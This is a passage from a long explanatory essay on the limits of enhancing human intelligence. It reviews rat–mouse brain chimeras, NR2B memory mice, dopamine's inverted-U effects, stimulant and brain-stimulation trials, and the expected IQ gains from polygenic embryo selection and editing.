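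*Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras* (Pluchino and Lombardi, 2024) describes an experiment by Huang and others. They disabled a gene that mouse embryos need to form a forebrain, which includes the cortex, then injected the embryos with rat stem cells that could form the forebrain instead. In 16 of 417 animals the whole forebrain came from rat cells, and in the rest it was a mixture. The animals grew and behaved normally.

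The rat cells developed at the pace of the mouse around them, even though the two species have evolved separately for 10 to 20 million years. The activity of their genes remained typical of rats. But rats and mice have similar brains, and many of the embryos failed, so the healthy animals were the ones in which the combination happened to work. In a related experiment, 956 injected embryos produced only eight newborns with traceable cells from both species, and only two of those lived longer than two weeks.

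Throesch and others used a similar method to give rat neurons to mice that could not smell. The rat cells partly restored the mice's ability to find food when the researchers had killed the mice's own smell neurons, but not when they had only silenced them. This may be partly because silenced neurons can still occupy places that the rat neurons could have used.

### Why evolution might favour adjustable brains

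The biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner proposed a general explanation for this flexibility, which they called facilitated variation. In a growing limb, for example, muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust to their surroundings instead of following a fixed plan. Nerves branch out and keep the connections that work, and vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. If a mutation lengthens the bones, the other tissues can grow to match without mutations of their own. Far more mutations therefore produce a usable limb than if every part needed separate instructions.

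Pallas makes the same argument about the brain. If a mutation adds neurons at one point in a pathway, changes in cell survival and branching can adjust the rest. Selection can favour this kind of adjustment for its immediate benefit, since no two brains grow in exactly the same way and development has to correct its own errors. An ability to accommodate new mutations could be a by-product, even though Yudkowsky is right that selection doesn't prepare a brain for future upgrades.

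The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano studied robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when something disturbs it. Feedback, spare parts and modular construction all contribute to it. For example, *Projection neurons are necessary for the maintenance of the mouse olfactory circuit* describes mice that could still detect odours fairly well with only 1–5% of the neurons that carry smell signals to the rest of the brain.

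However, Kitano also argued that systems robust against common disturbances tend to be fragile against unusual ones. The human body copes well with scarce food, for instance, but a constant surplus can lead to diabetes. By the same reasoning, the processes that adjust a growing brain may fail when a change falls outside the range they evolved to handle.

Evolution may produce modules simply because selection favours less wiring. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson simulated the evolution of small networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. When selection rewarded only accuracy, the networks usually became tangled. When it also penalised connections, the networks evolved more separate modules, often one for each side, and adapted faster to a new task. Wiring in real brains takes up space and uses energy, so the same pressure could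 have made them modular.

In a modular brain, a change to one part should disturb fewer of the others. But the new task in the simulation combined the same left and right patterns by a different rule, so the simulation shows that modules help when familiar pieces need a new arrangement, without showing that one piece can double in size.

### Where the adjustment stops

Much of this flexibility is greatest during critical periods, when experience early in life has an unusually strong effect on connections between neurons. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens could barely see with it, and most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The kittens' brains had adapted to the missing input through the same flexibility that lets a young brain adapt to a new one. Closing an adult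 cat's eye had much less effect.

People born with cataracts show the same limit. According to Mancuso and colleagues, surgery can't restore sight to an eye that had a cataract from childhood to adulthood while the other eye saw normally. Patients with cataracts in both eyes can gain more from late surgery. In India, Pawan Sinha's Project Prakash has given useful sight to many children and teenagers, but their vision usually remains much less sharp than normal. The colour-blind monkeys had an easier task because their visual circuits had worked since birth and lacked only one kind of signal.

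Early damage to the brain itself is often permanent too. Makin and Krakauer note that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lasting disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side by using the matching areas on the right, but those areas already take part in language in healthy people.

The most relevant question for enlargement is whether a function improves when it gets more cortex. Blind people often have unusually sharp touch or hearing, and their visual areas respond to sound and touch. Pallas attributes such gains to the remaining senses taking over unused cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that the visual areas may only be amplifying weak inputs that sighted people also have, and that there is no conclusive evidence that the primary visual cortex causes the improvement. Long practice could explain much of the improvement.

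The kittens are a more direct comparison, because the open eye gained influence over cortex that the two eyes normally share. Makin and Krakauer found no clear evidence that this eye saw any better. Unlike a third pigment, a larger frontal cortex would not bring in new information. Its extra neurons would probably form connections and survive, but the processes that connect them strengthen existing activity, whether or not that activity improves reasoning.

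## Smart mice, stimulants and brain stimulation

Some genetic changes, drugs and electric currents alter how a brain works without changing the size of its parts. Researchers can use them to test Yudkowsky's claim, based on psychosis, that brains tolerate only small shifts in some of their chemical settings. Drugs also allow a cleaner comparison than enlargement, because researchers can give the same person a drug one week and a placebo the next.

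### Mice with a juvenile receptor

The best-known memory enhancement in an animal acts on the NMDA receptor, a channel in a neuron's membrane that opens only when two things happen close together. Another neuron must release glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, which binds to the receptor, and the receiving neuron must be active, which drives out a magnesium ion that blocks the channel. Calcium then flows in and starts the reactions that strengthen the connection between the two neurons. Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, describes the receptor as a coincidence detector because it can link two separate events.

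One of the receptor's protein subunits has two main forms in the forebrain, NR2A and NR2B, and currents last longer through receptors with NR2B. Suppose that glutamate keeps one receptor ready to open for 50 milliseconds and another for 200. If the receiving neuron becomes active 100 milliseconds after the glutamate arrives, only the second receptor opens and can register the link. The amount of NR2B falls as an animal matures, which may be one reason adults learn some things less easily than the young.

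In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and others gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain. Tsien told the journalist Leff (1999) that they wanted to see whether adult receptors would stay open longer, as juvenile ones do. Flinn (2016) reports in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* that currents through the receptors were nearly the same in altered and ordinary mice until they were 10 days old. By day 18 the currents had fallen in ordinary mice but stayed high in the altered ones. The altered mice then did better on a range of tests.

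| Test | Mice with extra NR2B, compared with ordinary mice |
|---|---|
| Recognising a familiar object | Still recognised it after three days, when ordinary mice had forgotten it |
| Fearing a place or tone linked to a shock | Froze more after an hour, a day and ten days |
| Learning that the place or tone was now safe | Stopped freezing sooner |
| Finding a hidden platform in a pool | Faster in the third and fourth sessions, before ordinary mice caught up |

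*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2011) also reported that mice with extra NR2B had better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reported better memory in rats with extra NR2B.

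The change may not have gone far beyond the tested range. In 2001 Tang and others let some of the mice spend three hours a day for two weeks in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel. In ordinary mice, this raised NR2B by 250%. These mice matched the altered ones on the fear tests. On the object test, they did as well as altered mice that had stayed in standard cages, though altered mice that had also used the box did best. So part of the original advantage probably came from comparing the altered mice with animals in dull surroundings. Wild mice, which lead more varied lives, might gain less from the extra gene.

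### Pain, and the other memory mutations

*Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2001) found that mice with extra NR2B behaved normally in tests of brief pain but reacted more strongly to inflammation. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the spot more than ordinary mice did. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports the same result in a second line of mice. NR2B had increased in two forebrain areas involved in pain, but not in the spinal cord. The process that strengthens memories may therefore also prolong the response to an injury. This harm does not impair thinking, so it fits Algernon's Law better than the tuning argument.

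Other changes to the same receptor did harm memory. Learning depends on strengthening some connections and weakening irrelevant ones, which reduces background noise. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning*, a 2014 study, compared mice with several altered subunits. Extra NR2B made strengthening easier and left weakening intact, and memory improved. A hybrid subunit, NR2B with the tail of NR2A, also made strengthening easier but disrupted weakening, and these mice had poor memories. The two processes do seem to need the right balance, but this is tuning within a single connection, so it is little evidence about whether large brain regions are tuned to one another's size.

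Lee lists 47 genetic changes that improved memory in mice, although most of the mutant mice that neuroscientists make have impaired brain function. Researchers deleted a gene in 26 of the 47 cases. The evolutionary optimality challenge is severe for these deletions. Random mutations often disable genes, so natural selection has probably had many chances to keep such changes, and they may well have drawbacks that the memory tests missed.

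For 17 of the 47 changes, Lee reports an improvement on only one type of test, usually the hidden platform. Two of the changes made mice better at finding the platform but worse at remembering a place where they had received shocks. According to the 2024 review *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription*, several of the changes act on the same chain of reactions, which leads from the NMDA receptor to a protein that switches on genes for lasting memories. Combining them might therefore improve memory much less than the sum of the separate improvements.

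Attempts to use these findings in people have mostly aimed to treat a disability. One of the deletions removes part of a receptor for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. The drug company Roche tested basmisanil, which dampens the same type of receptor, in people with Down syndrome, but the drug did not improve their thinking. Another deletion removes the enzyme PDE4D. In a 2021 trial, 30 men with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, did better on some language tests while taking a drug that partly blocks this enzyme. Neither trial tested whether such a drug would raise a healthy person's memory above normal.

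### Dopamine and the inverted U

Dopamine helps neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing while a person holds something in mind. With too little dopamine, this activity fades or gives way to distractions, and with too much, many of the neurons fire less. Working memory is therefore best at a middle level of dopamine.

The same dose can then help one person and harm another. As an illustration, suppose that

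score = 100 − (*d* − 10)²

where *d* is a person's dopamine level in arbitrary units. Someone who starts at 6 scores 84, and someone who starts at 11 scores 99. A pill that adds 4 units takes the first person to the peak, with a score of 100, but takes the second to 15, with a score of 75. Half a pill raises the first score to 96 and lowers the second to 91. The average of the two scores falls by 4 points with a full pill and rises by 2 with half, so a trial that reported only averages could miss both the benefit and the harm.

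In the toy formula for brain size, more tissue was useful in itself, so a small enough enlargement of one part always helped. Dopamine, however, has a best level. Any increase makes a person already at that level worse off, though a very small one does little harm because the dopamine curve is almost flat at the top. The tuning argument is therefore stronger for chemical levels than for the sizes of brain parts.

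Experiments in people fit the inverted U fairly well. In 2003 Venkata Mattay and others gave amphetamine, which raises dopamine, to people with different versions of a gene for an enzyme that breaks dopamine down. The drug made the prefrontal cortex work more efficiently in people with the fast-acting enzyme, who probably have less dopamine there. In people with the slow-acting enzyme, it made the region less efficient at the hardest level of a memory task. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, helped only people with lower IQs. In a 2009 study by Martha Farah and others, amphetamine helped low scorers on a word puzzle and made high scorers worse.

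Comparing low and high scorers gives weaker evidence than the genetic study, because people can score badly for many reasons besides low dopamine. Low scorers also tend to improve on a second test because they had bad luck on the first, and researchers need a placebo to separate this improvement from the drug's effect.

### Stimulants and a packing problem

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested stimulants on a harder problem than most laboratory tests use. People had to choose items of different weights and values to put in a knapsack, maximizing the total value without exceeding a weight limit.

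A simple rule is to start with the item worth most per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth £60, while two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth £45. The rule picks the £60 item, which leaves no room for the other two, although together they are worth £90. The researchers rated each problem from 0 to 4 by how many items a person had to choose before the rule would give the best answer. This example has a rating of 1.

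Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took one of three drugs or a placebo, without knowing which, and tried eight problems twice. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe.

| Drug and dose | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt | Correlation between quality of effort on the drug and on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
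| Methylphenidate (Ritalin), 30 mg | 29 seconds | 6.1 | −0.43 |
| Dextroamphetamine, 15 mg | 19 seconds | 7.2 | −0.21 |
| Modafinil, 200 mg | 9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) | −0.55 |

The drugs made people put in more effort but did not significantly change the share of problems they solved, which was about half. The average value of the knapsacks fell slightly. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo.

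The researchers measured quality of effort by how much value each move added. It fell on all three drugs, on average by as much as if the problems had been 1.5 points harder. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a person who makes extra moves to check a good answer adds less value per move without thinking any worse. People's first full knapsacks are better evidence of how well they were thinking. On the drugs, these had fewer items in common with the best solution, which suggests that people started less systematically and then worked longer to make up for it.

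The negative correlations mean that people whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to be worse than average on a drug, and vice versa. Luck alone would weaken the correlation between the two sessions but would not make it negative. An inverted U could produce this pattern if the better performers were already near the peak.

People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa. A single curve for dopamine is too simple to explain this. Both drugs raise dopamine, so a person whom one drug pushes past the peak should usually do badly on the other too. Bowman and colleagues also couldn't predict from standard cognitive tests who would benefit, so people can't easily work out in advance whether a stimulant will help them.

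### What stimulants do for healthy adults

Reviews of other experiments find small benefits for particular abilities. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) cites a pooled analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but none on attention or executive function. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, found that amphetamine and methylphenidate help learning mainly when the test comes after a delay, which suggests they help the brain store memories.

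*Pills or Push-Ups?*, another 2015 review, found that modafinil consistently improves attention, even in people who have slept normally. However, a review of 31 trials found no significant change in memory, and the drug may impair creative and flexible thinking.

In 2020 Carl Roberts and others pooled trials of all three drugs in healthy adults. The average benefit was about a fifth of a standard deviation for methylphenidate and about an eighth for modafinil, and amphetamine had no clear effect. If the methylphenidate gain applied to an IQ test, it would add about three points while the drug lasted.

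*The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, is more positive about methylphenidate, listing benefits for working memory, processing speed and self-control. It also describes work by Nora Volkow and others in which the drug made dull tasks such as mathematical exercises seem more interesting, which may explain much of its appeal to students. Students who find revision less boring will probably do more of it, and could learn more over a term even if the drug did not improve their reasoning. A single session with knapsack problems would not detect that benefit.

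### Electric currents and new numbers

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Neurons near the positive electrode usually become a little easier to activate, and those near the negative one a little harder.

Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, used this method on the parietal lobes while people spent six days learning made-up symbols for numbers. To test whether people then read the symbols automatically, they showed them two symbols and asked which was physically larger, ignoring the numbers the symbols stood for. If a small symbol with a high value slows the answer, the person must be reading the value without trying to.

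People read the symbols more automatically when the positive electrode was on the right and the negative one on the left, and did worse when the electrodes were reversed. According to the 2022 review *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, the improvement was still present six months later but applied to the trained symbols, not to numbers in general.

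In 2013, Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh reported a trade-off in another experiment that trained people on new symbols for six days. Stimulating the parietal lobes helped people learn the symbols' values but made them read the symbols less automatically. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex slowed learning but made reading more automatic. A researcher who tested only one of these skills would have found only an improvement or only a loss.

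The experiment had only 19 participants, according to *Can transcranial electrical stimulation improve learning difficulties in atypical brain development?*, a 2013 review. They were divided among parietal, prefrontal and sham stimulation, with about six people in each group, so one or two unusual learners could have changed the result. Much of the current flows through the scalp without reaching the brain, so its effect probably varies from person to person.

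There seems to be no exact replication, but part of the result has some support. In 2013 the parietal group had the positive electrode on the left, the arrangement that had made reading less automatic in 2010. That earlier study came from the same laboratory and had only 15 participants. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2020 review, cites similar trade-offs in other stimulation studies, involving mental calculation, visual attention and switching between rules. *Anodal High-definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Left (but not Right) Parietal Cortex*, from 2024, found that stimulating the left side helped mental arithmetic, but that is a different skill from learning new symbols, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the trade-off there.

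### Focus, flexibility and forgetting

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't already smarter if simple changes, such as the extra NR2B in Tang's mice, can improve memory. As a general explanation for such results, they proposed that natural selection has had to balance competing demands, some within a single task and others between different tasks.

The main conflict within a task is between focus and flexibility. A person who gives up on each idea too soon gets little from it, and a person who sticks with one too long misses better ideas. Hills and Hertwig illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose that *t* seconds spent on one idea bring a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so that each extra second adds less than the one before, and that switching to a new idea takes five seconds. The average payoff per second is then

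(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

The payoff is highest, at 0.104, when the person stays with each idea for about 2.9 seconds. It is 0.075 at one second per idea and 0.067 at ten. A drug that lengthened focus from one second to three would help, but one that lengthened it from three seconds to ten would cut the payoff by more than a third. The inverted U in this model comes from the structure of the task, so it would appear even if the brain's chemistry had no best level.

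The same reasoning may help explain the knapsack results, but it doesn't fit them closely. People on stimulants did spend longer on each problem, but they also moved more items in and out, which looks more like restless searching than too much focus on one solution.

Hills and Hertwig argued that a gain in one ability can mean a loss in another. Their example for memory was Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose recall seemed to have no limit. He complained that he could not recognise faces, because he noticed every change of expression. They suggested that people need to forget details to see what different experiences have in common. But one man's difficulty with faces could have had another cause, and the mice with extra NR2B don't fit a simple conflict between remembering and forgetting, because they kept their fears longer and also lost them sooner when the danger had gone.

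Another problem for a broad theory of trade-offs is that people who do well on one mental test usually do better than average on others. If being good at one kind of thinking generally made people bad at another, many of the correlations between tests would be negative. But differences between existing people may not show what would happen if a drug pushed one ability far above its normal level. Hills and Hertwig's account is most convincing for changes of that kind.

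### Why the brain doesn't make more acetylcholine

Yudkowsky applied the evolutionary optimality challenge to acetylcholine, a signalling chemical that some memory drugs increase. He asked why the brain does not already produce more of it if more would improve memory without any drawback. Perhaps the extra memories would use up limited space, or the person would forget something else.

A reader of the essay replied that ancestral humans may have lacked the food. This is a good explanation for why brains aren't larger, but a weaker one here, because making slightly more of one signalling chemical probably uses little energy. Side effects don't settle the question either. Drugs that raise acetylcholine can cause nausea and slow the heart because they also act outside the brain, but evolution could have raised the level in the brain alone.

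A more interesting possibility is that acetylcholine affects how much a person's beliefs change with each new observation. *Cognitive Enhancers* (2018), an openly speculative essay, describes experiments with galantamine, an Alzheimer's drug that raises acetylcholine. When a cue in one experiment became more or less reliable, people on the drug adjusted slightly faster. The essay compares this to the learning rate of an artificial neural network, which can be written as

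new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (observation − old estimate)

where *r* is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate is 10 and an observation of 14 arrives. If the observation is a fluke, a learner with *r* at 0.1 moves only to 10.4, while one with *r* at 0.5 is misled as far as 12. If the true value really has changed to 14, five such observations take the slow learner to 11.6 and the fast one to 13.9. The best rate therefore depends on how reliable the observations are.

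This would answer the challenge well, because the trade-off has changed. A student may benefit from a higher learning rate than a hunter needed, since most sentences in a textbook are true, while a shape in the grass was often a false alarm. The biology is uncertain, however. *Cognitive Enhancers* also cites an experiment in which scopolamine, which blocks some acetylcholine receptors, did not change the learning rate.

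Bostrom and Sandberg give a similar answer for drugs that aid concentration. Ancestral humans needed to notice predators and enemies at the edge of their vision and had little use for shutting out distractions. Today many people have to concentrate on abstract material for hours and lose little by being less alert to movement around them. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil, which people use to sleep less. If sleep only saved energy, plentiful food would make it less necessary, but sleep has other functions that scientists don't fully understand.

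Some of these trade-offs are worth making. A surgeon called in at night may reasonably accept worse sleep afterwards to stay alert, and a student might accept slower automatic reading of new symbols to learn them sooner. A drug also wears off, so a person can take it only for tasks that suit it. The brain adjusts its own chemistry from moment to moment, but it can't do so in advance for an exam that starts in an hour.

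The brain's ability to adjust can help a new part fit in with the others during growth, but it can also cancel the benefit of a stimulant that an adult takes every day. Regular coffee drinkers become less sensitive to caffeine and feel tired without it, so part of the benefit of their first cup of the day is relief from withdrawal.

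## Selecting or editing embryos for intelligence

Choosing among embryos affects the brain from the start of life, whereas drugs and electric currents mostly act on a brain that has already formed. Every part of the brain can therefore develop around the chosen genetic differences. These differences are called variants, and they occur at places in the genome where healthy people differ from one another. Thousands of variants have tiny effects on intelligence, and natural selection has already tested the common ones in a great many people. But an embryo with far more of the favourable variants than anyone has ever had would still be an untested combination.

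Parents can already pay a company to rank a few embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight says that editing many variants in one embryo "may be quite a few years away" (SynBioBeta, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

### How a polygenic score works

Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result. A polygenic score is the prediction they get by adding up these small effects for one person:

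score = sum over all variants of (effect per copy × number of copies)

A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant. Suppose three variants are worth +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3 IQ points per copy. Someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others has a score of 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3, or +0.2 points. Real scores use many more variants. The intelligence score of Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, uses about seven million, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

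R², the usual measure of a polygenic score's accuracy, is the share of the variation in test results that the score accounts for. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that earlier scores reached an R² of at most 11% for cognitive abilities among unrelated people.

### Why siblings are harder to tell apart

A couple's embryos are siblings, who differ less from one another than strangers do. Each inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so their scores have only half the variance found in the general population, even with better data.

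Family background also contributes to a score's accuracy among unrelated people. Comparing siblings mostly removes this contribution, as it did for brain size. For example, a variant that is more common in families with many books will predict children's test results even if it has no effect on the brain, but it won't predict which of two siblings does better. UC Davis reports that a score for years of schooling accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

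Newer genetic scores for intelligence seem to lose much less of their predictive power within families. When one company tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, the correlation with test results was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families. Outsiders can't fully check this because the company has kept its exact method secret. However, its researchers reached similar conclusions with a score they built from published data.

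Geneticists still don't fully understand what these scores measure. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, describes a strange result from UK Biobank. Variants that seemed to raise a child's intelligence when the child carried them tended to be associated with lower intelligence in the child when only the parents carried them. The correlation between the two effects was −0.59. Differences between people who volunteer for research and those who don't may explain part of this, but probably not all.

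### The best of five embryos

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos, compared with picking one at random, is

gain = 1.16 × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and 1.16 is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of five random draws exceeds the mean. Dividing by two accounts for the smaller variance among siblings. R² should include only the accuracy that remains when comparing siblings. An R² of 5% gives a gain of about 2.8 IQ points, and 10% gives about 3.9. The 1.16 rises to 1.54 with ten embryos and 3.24 with a thousand.

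| R² within families | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 10.9 points |
| 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 15.0 points |

Doubling the gain requires four times the accuracy or a very large number of embryos. Clinics can't produce a thousand embryos for one couple today. They may be able to if researchers learn to make human eggs from ordinary body cells, which Herasight considers a priority.

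The formula assumes that the effects of variants add up, that the score works as well in this family as in the people researchers tested it on, and that the parents choose only on IQ. It also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often doesn't happen. If R² is 10% and the parents have to use their second choice, the expected gain falls from 3.9 points to 1.7. The score may also predict less well for people of other ancestries, because most of the data come from people of European descent. Among African American children, the score that the company tested on siblings kept only about two thirds of its strength, which would cut the gain by about a third.

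If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5, a child selected for an average gain of 3.9 points would outscore an unselected sibling only about 60% of the time. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of prediction against real families, using height. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes the sample as 28 families with up to 20 children each. In most of them, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

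Small average gains matter more at the extremes. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) quotes Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the testing company Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of tripling a child's chance of getting into MIT. Raising the average IQ from 100 to 105 would almost triple the share of people above 145, from about one in 740 to one in 260. But nearly all the selected children would still fall below that level.

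### What companies sell

Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among five embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Shai Carmi, who led that work, thought larger gains might be possible in 20 years or so, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. Within about six years, companies were claiming larger gains.

In June 2025, Nucleus announced a $5,999 service that it said would help parents choose embryos for intelligence, longevity, eye colour and left-handedness, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claimed gains of six to nine IQ points, depending on the number of embryos.

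Nucleus released a new set of scores in September 2026, and its founder, Kian Sadeghi, said they could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents would not otherwise choose the worst embryo, so the fair comparison is with an average one. The expected gain is then about seven points with ten embryos and about five with five. Both estimates agree with the formula if R² is 19%, the accuracy Nucleus reports among siblings.

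The 19% includes a correction for noise in the test, a short UK Biobank quiz. Nave and colleagues used the same quiz and made a similar correction. It is reasonable here too, because a child's genes affect the ability itself, however noisily the quiz measures it. For the other company's score, the correction raises R² from about 13% to 21%, but it raises the gain from five embryos only from 4.4 points to 5.6.

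The sceptical essay uses a large study of siblings to put the ceiling for any score of this type at 14%, or about six points from ten embryos. That ceiling isn't corrected for noisy tests, so the companies' corrected figures don't contradict it. *Embryo selection*, an older analysis of data on unrelated people, set the ceiling at no less than 33%, or about nine points from ten embryos. On any of these estimates, choosing among ten embryos gains less than one standard deviation.

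An American advertising watchdog ruled in September 2026 that Nucleus had not shown it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The ruling doesn't refute the expected gain, because selecting embryos by score can raise average IQ even if the score often fails to pick the best one. But it does mean that parents should not expect to get the cleverest child their embryos could produce.

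The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main US body for fertility doctors, advises clinics not to offer polygenic embryo screening, even for disease (*Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, 2025). It says that choosing traits such as intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine. It adds that many couples have too few embryos for ranking to help, and that selecting for one trait may change others. British law allows embryo screening only for serious disease. Porneso (2026) notes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that scientists disagree about the technology.

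Selecting embryos doesn't test the tuning argument, because choosing among five embryos, or even a thousand, produces a child whom the same parents could have had by chance. Editing could give a child a combination of variants that no parents could pass on.

### Hundreds of edits

A simple model shows how much room there is to raise intelligence. It assumes that 10,000 variants affect intelligence (Hsu's estimate of the number of genes involved), all equally common and equally strong. An average person then has 10,000 favourable copies out of a possible 20,000. The standard deviation is only about 71 copies, so someone three standard deviations above the mean has about 10,212. If these variants account for half the variation in IQ, each copy is worth 0.15 points, and 300 extra copies would add 45.

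*How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of editing, predicts even larger gains from 300 edits, because an editor could choose the variants with the largest effects. It predicts that with data from a million genomes, each paired with an IQ score, editing could produce a person more predisposed to genius than anyone who has ever lived. Its estimate of the gain from 500 edits was revised after publication, from about 50 IQ points to about 85.

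A critic with experience in data science objected to the extrapolation. Adding 85 points to an average person's IQ gives 185, a level that only about 60 people alive should reach if IQ follows a normal curve. A model can fit the roughly 95% of people who score between 70 and 130 very well and still be badly wrong at 185. Intelligence tests would not reveal the error. Even a defender of the estimate thought researchers could validate scores only up to about 150 to 170.

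The defender's best example was Shawn Bradley, a former basketball player about seven standard deviations taller than average. A study found that Bradley had unusually many ordinary genetic variants that increase height, so their effects seem to keep adding up far from the mean. But the researchers chose Bradley partly because he was healthy, unlike many extremely tall people, whose growth hormone is abnormal. Being taller may also require less coordination between parts than thinking does.

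### What breeders achieved

Farm animals and crops provide much better evidence that additive effects can continue beyond the original range. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding maize for the oil in its kernels. Over a century, the average rose from about 5% to about 20%, far above any plant in the original field. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and others raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg.

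Under the model above, this can happen without new mutations. Almost no animal in the starting population has many more favourable copies than average. Breeders bring together copies scattered across many animals, and after enough generations the average animal has more of them than any animal had at the start.

The animals also developed serious problems. Fast-growing chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts, and farmers have to ration food for the parent birds because heavy ones breed badly. Dairy cows became less fertile over the decades in which their milk yields rose. That decline slowed once breeders began selecting for fertility as well, which suggests that breeders can avoid at least some side effects if they measure them.

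According to the sceptical essay, animal breeding is a poor guide to human embryos because breeders control the animals' surroundings. Breeders can also choose a few fathers from an enormous population in every generation, while a couple has only a handful of embryos. These points count against large gains from embryo selection, but less against editing, which doesn't depend on the number of embryos.

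More importantly for editing, breeding takes many generations, during which the most harmful variants tend to drop out, as they probably did in the guppies. An embryo with 300 edits would receive all the changes at once, without this filtering. Also, the chickens were selected for weight, and no comparable experiment has raised an animal's general intelligence to several standard deviations above its starting range.

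### Overshooting, side effects and the wrong variant

Some variants may adjust a setting that has a best level, like dopamine in the previous section. Suppose performance follows the same curve, 100 − (*d* − 10)², and that *d* averages 8 across people, with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly everyone is below the best level, so in a study, every variant that raises *d* will be associated with better performance. If an editor gives an average person copies of these variants that each raise *d* by 0.1, the first 20 improve performance from 96 to the peak of 100. After 40 copies, performance is back at 96, and after 60 it is at 84. This decline would be hard to detect in the study's data because almost nobody in it has *d* above 10.

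Genetic variants that affect intelligence also have other effects on the body. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) quotes Myers's criticism of Hsu, in which he compares Hsu's plan to designing a car for speed alone. Nearly every part of a car affects its speed, but changing them all to increase speed may spoil everything else about the car.

The evidence on such side effects is mixed. According to the sceptical essay, variants for higher IQ tend to go with a higher risk of autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and lower conscientiousness (−0.25), and choosing among ten embryos for educational attainment could make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely. But the company that tested its score on siblings also checked 20 psychological traits in more than 5,000 American children, and those with higher scores had fewer attention problems and no more autistic traits.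 The children were only nine or ten, though, which is too young for most cases of bipolar disorder to appear. Their scores were also in the ordinary range, so harm that begins only after hundreds of edits might not have shown up.

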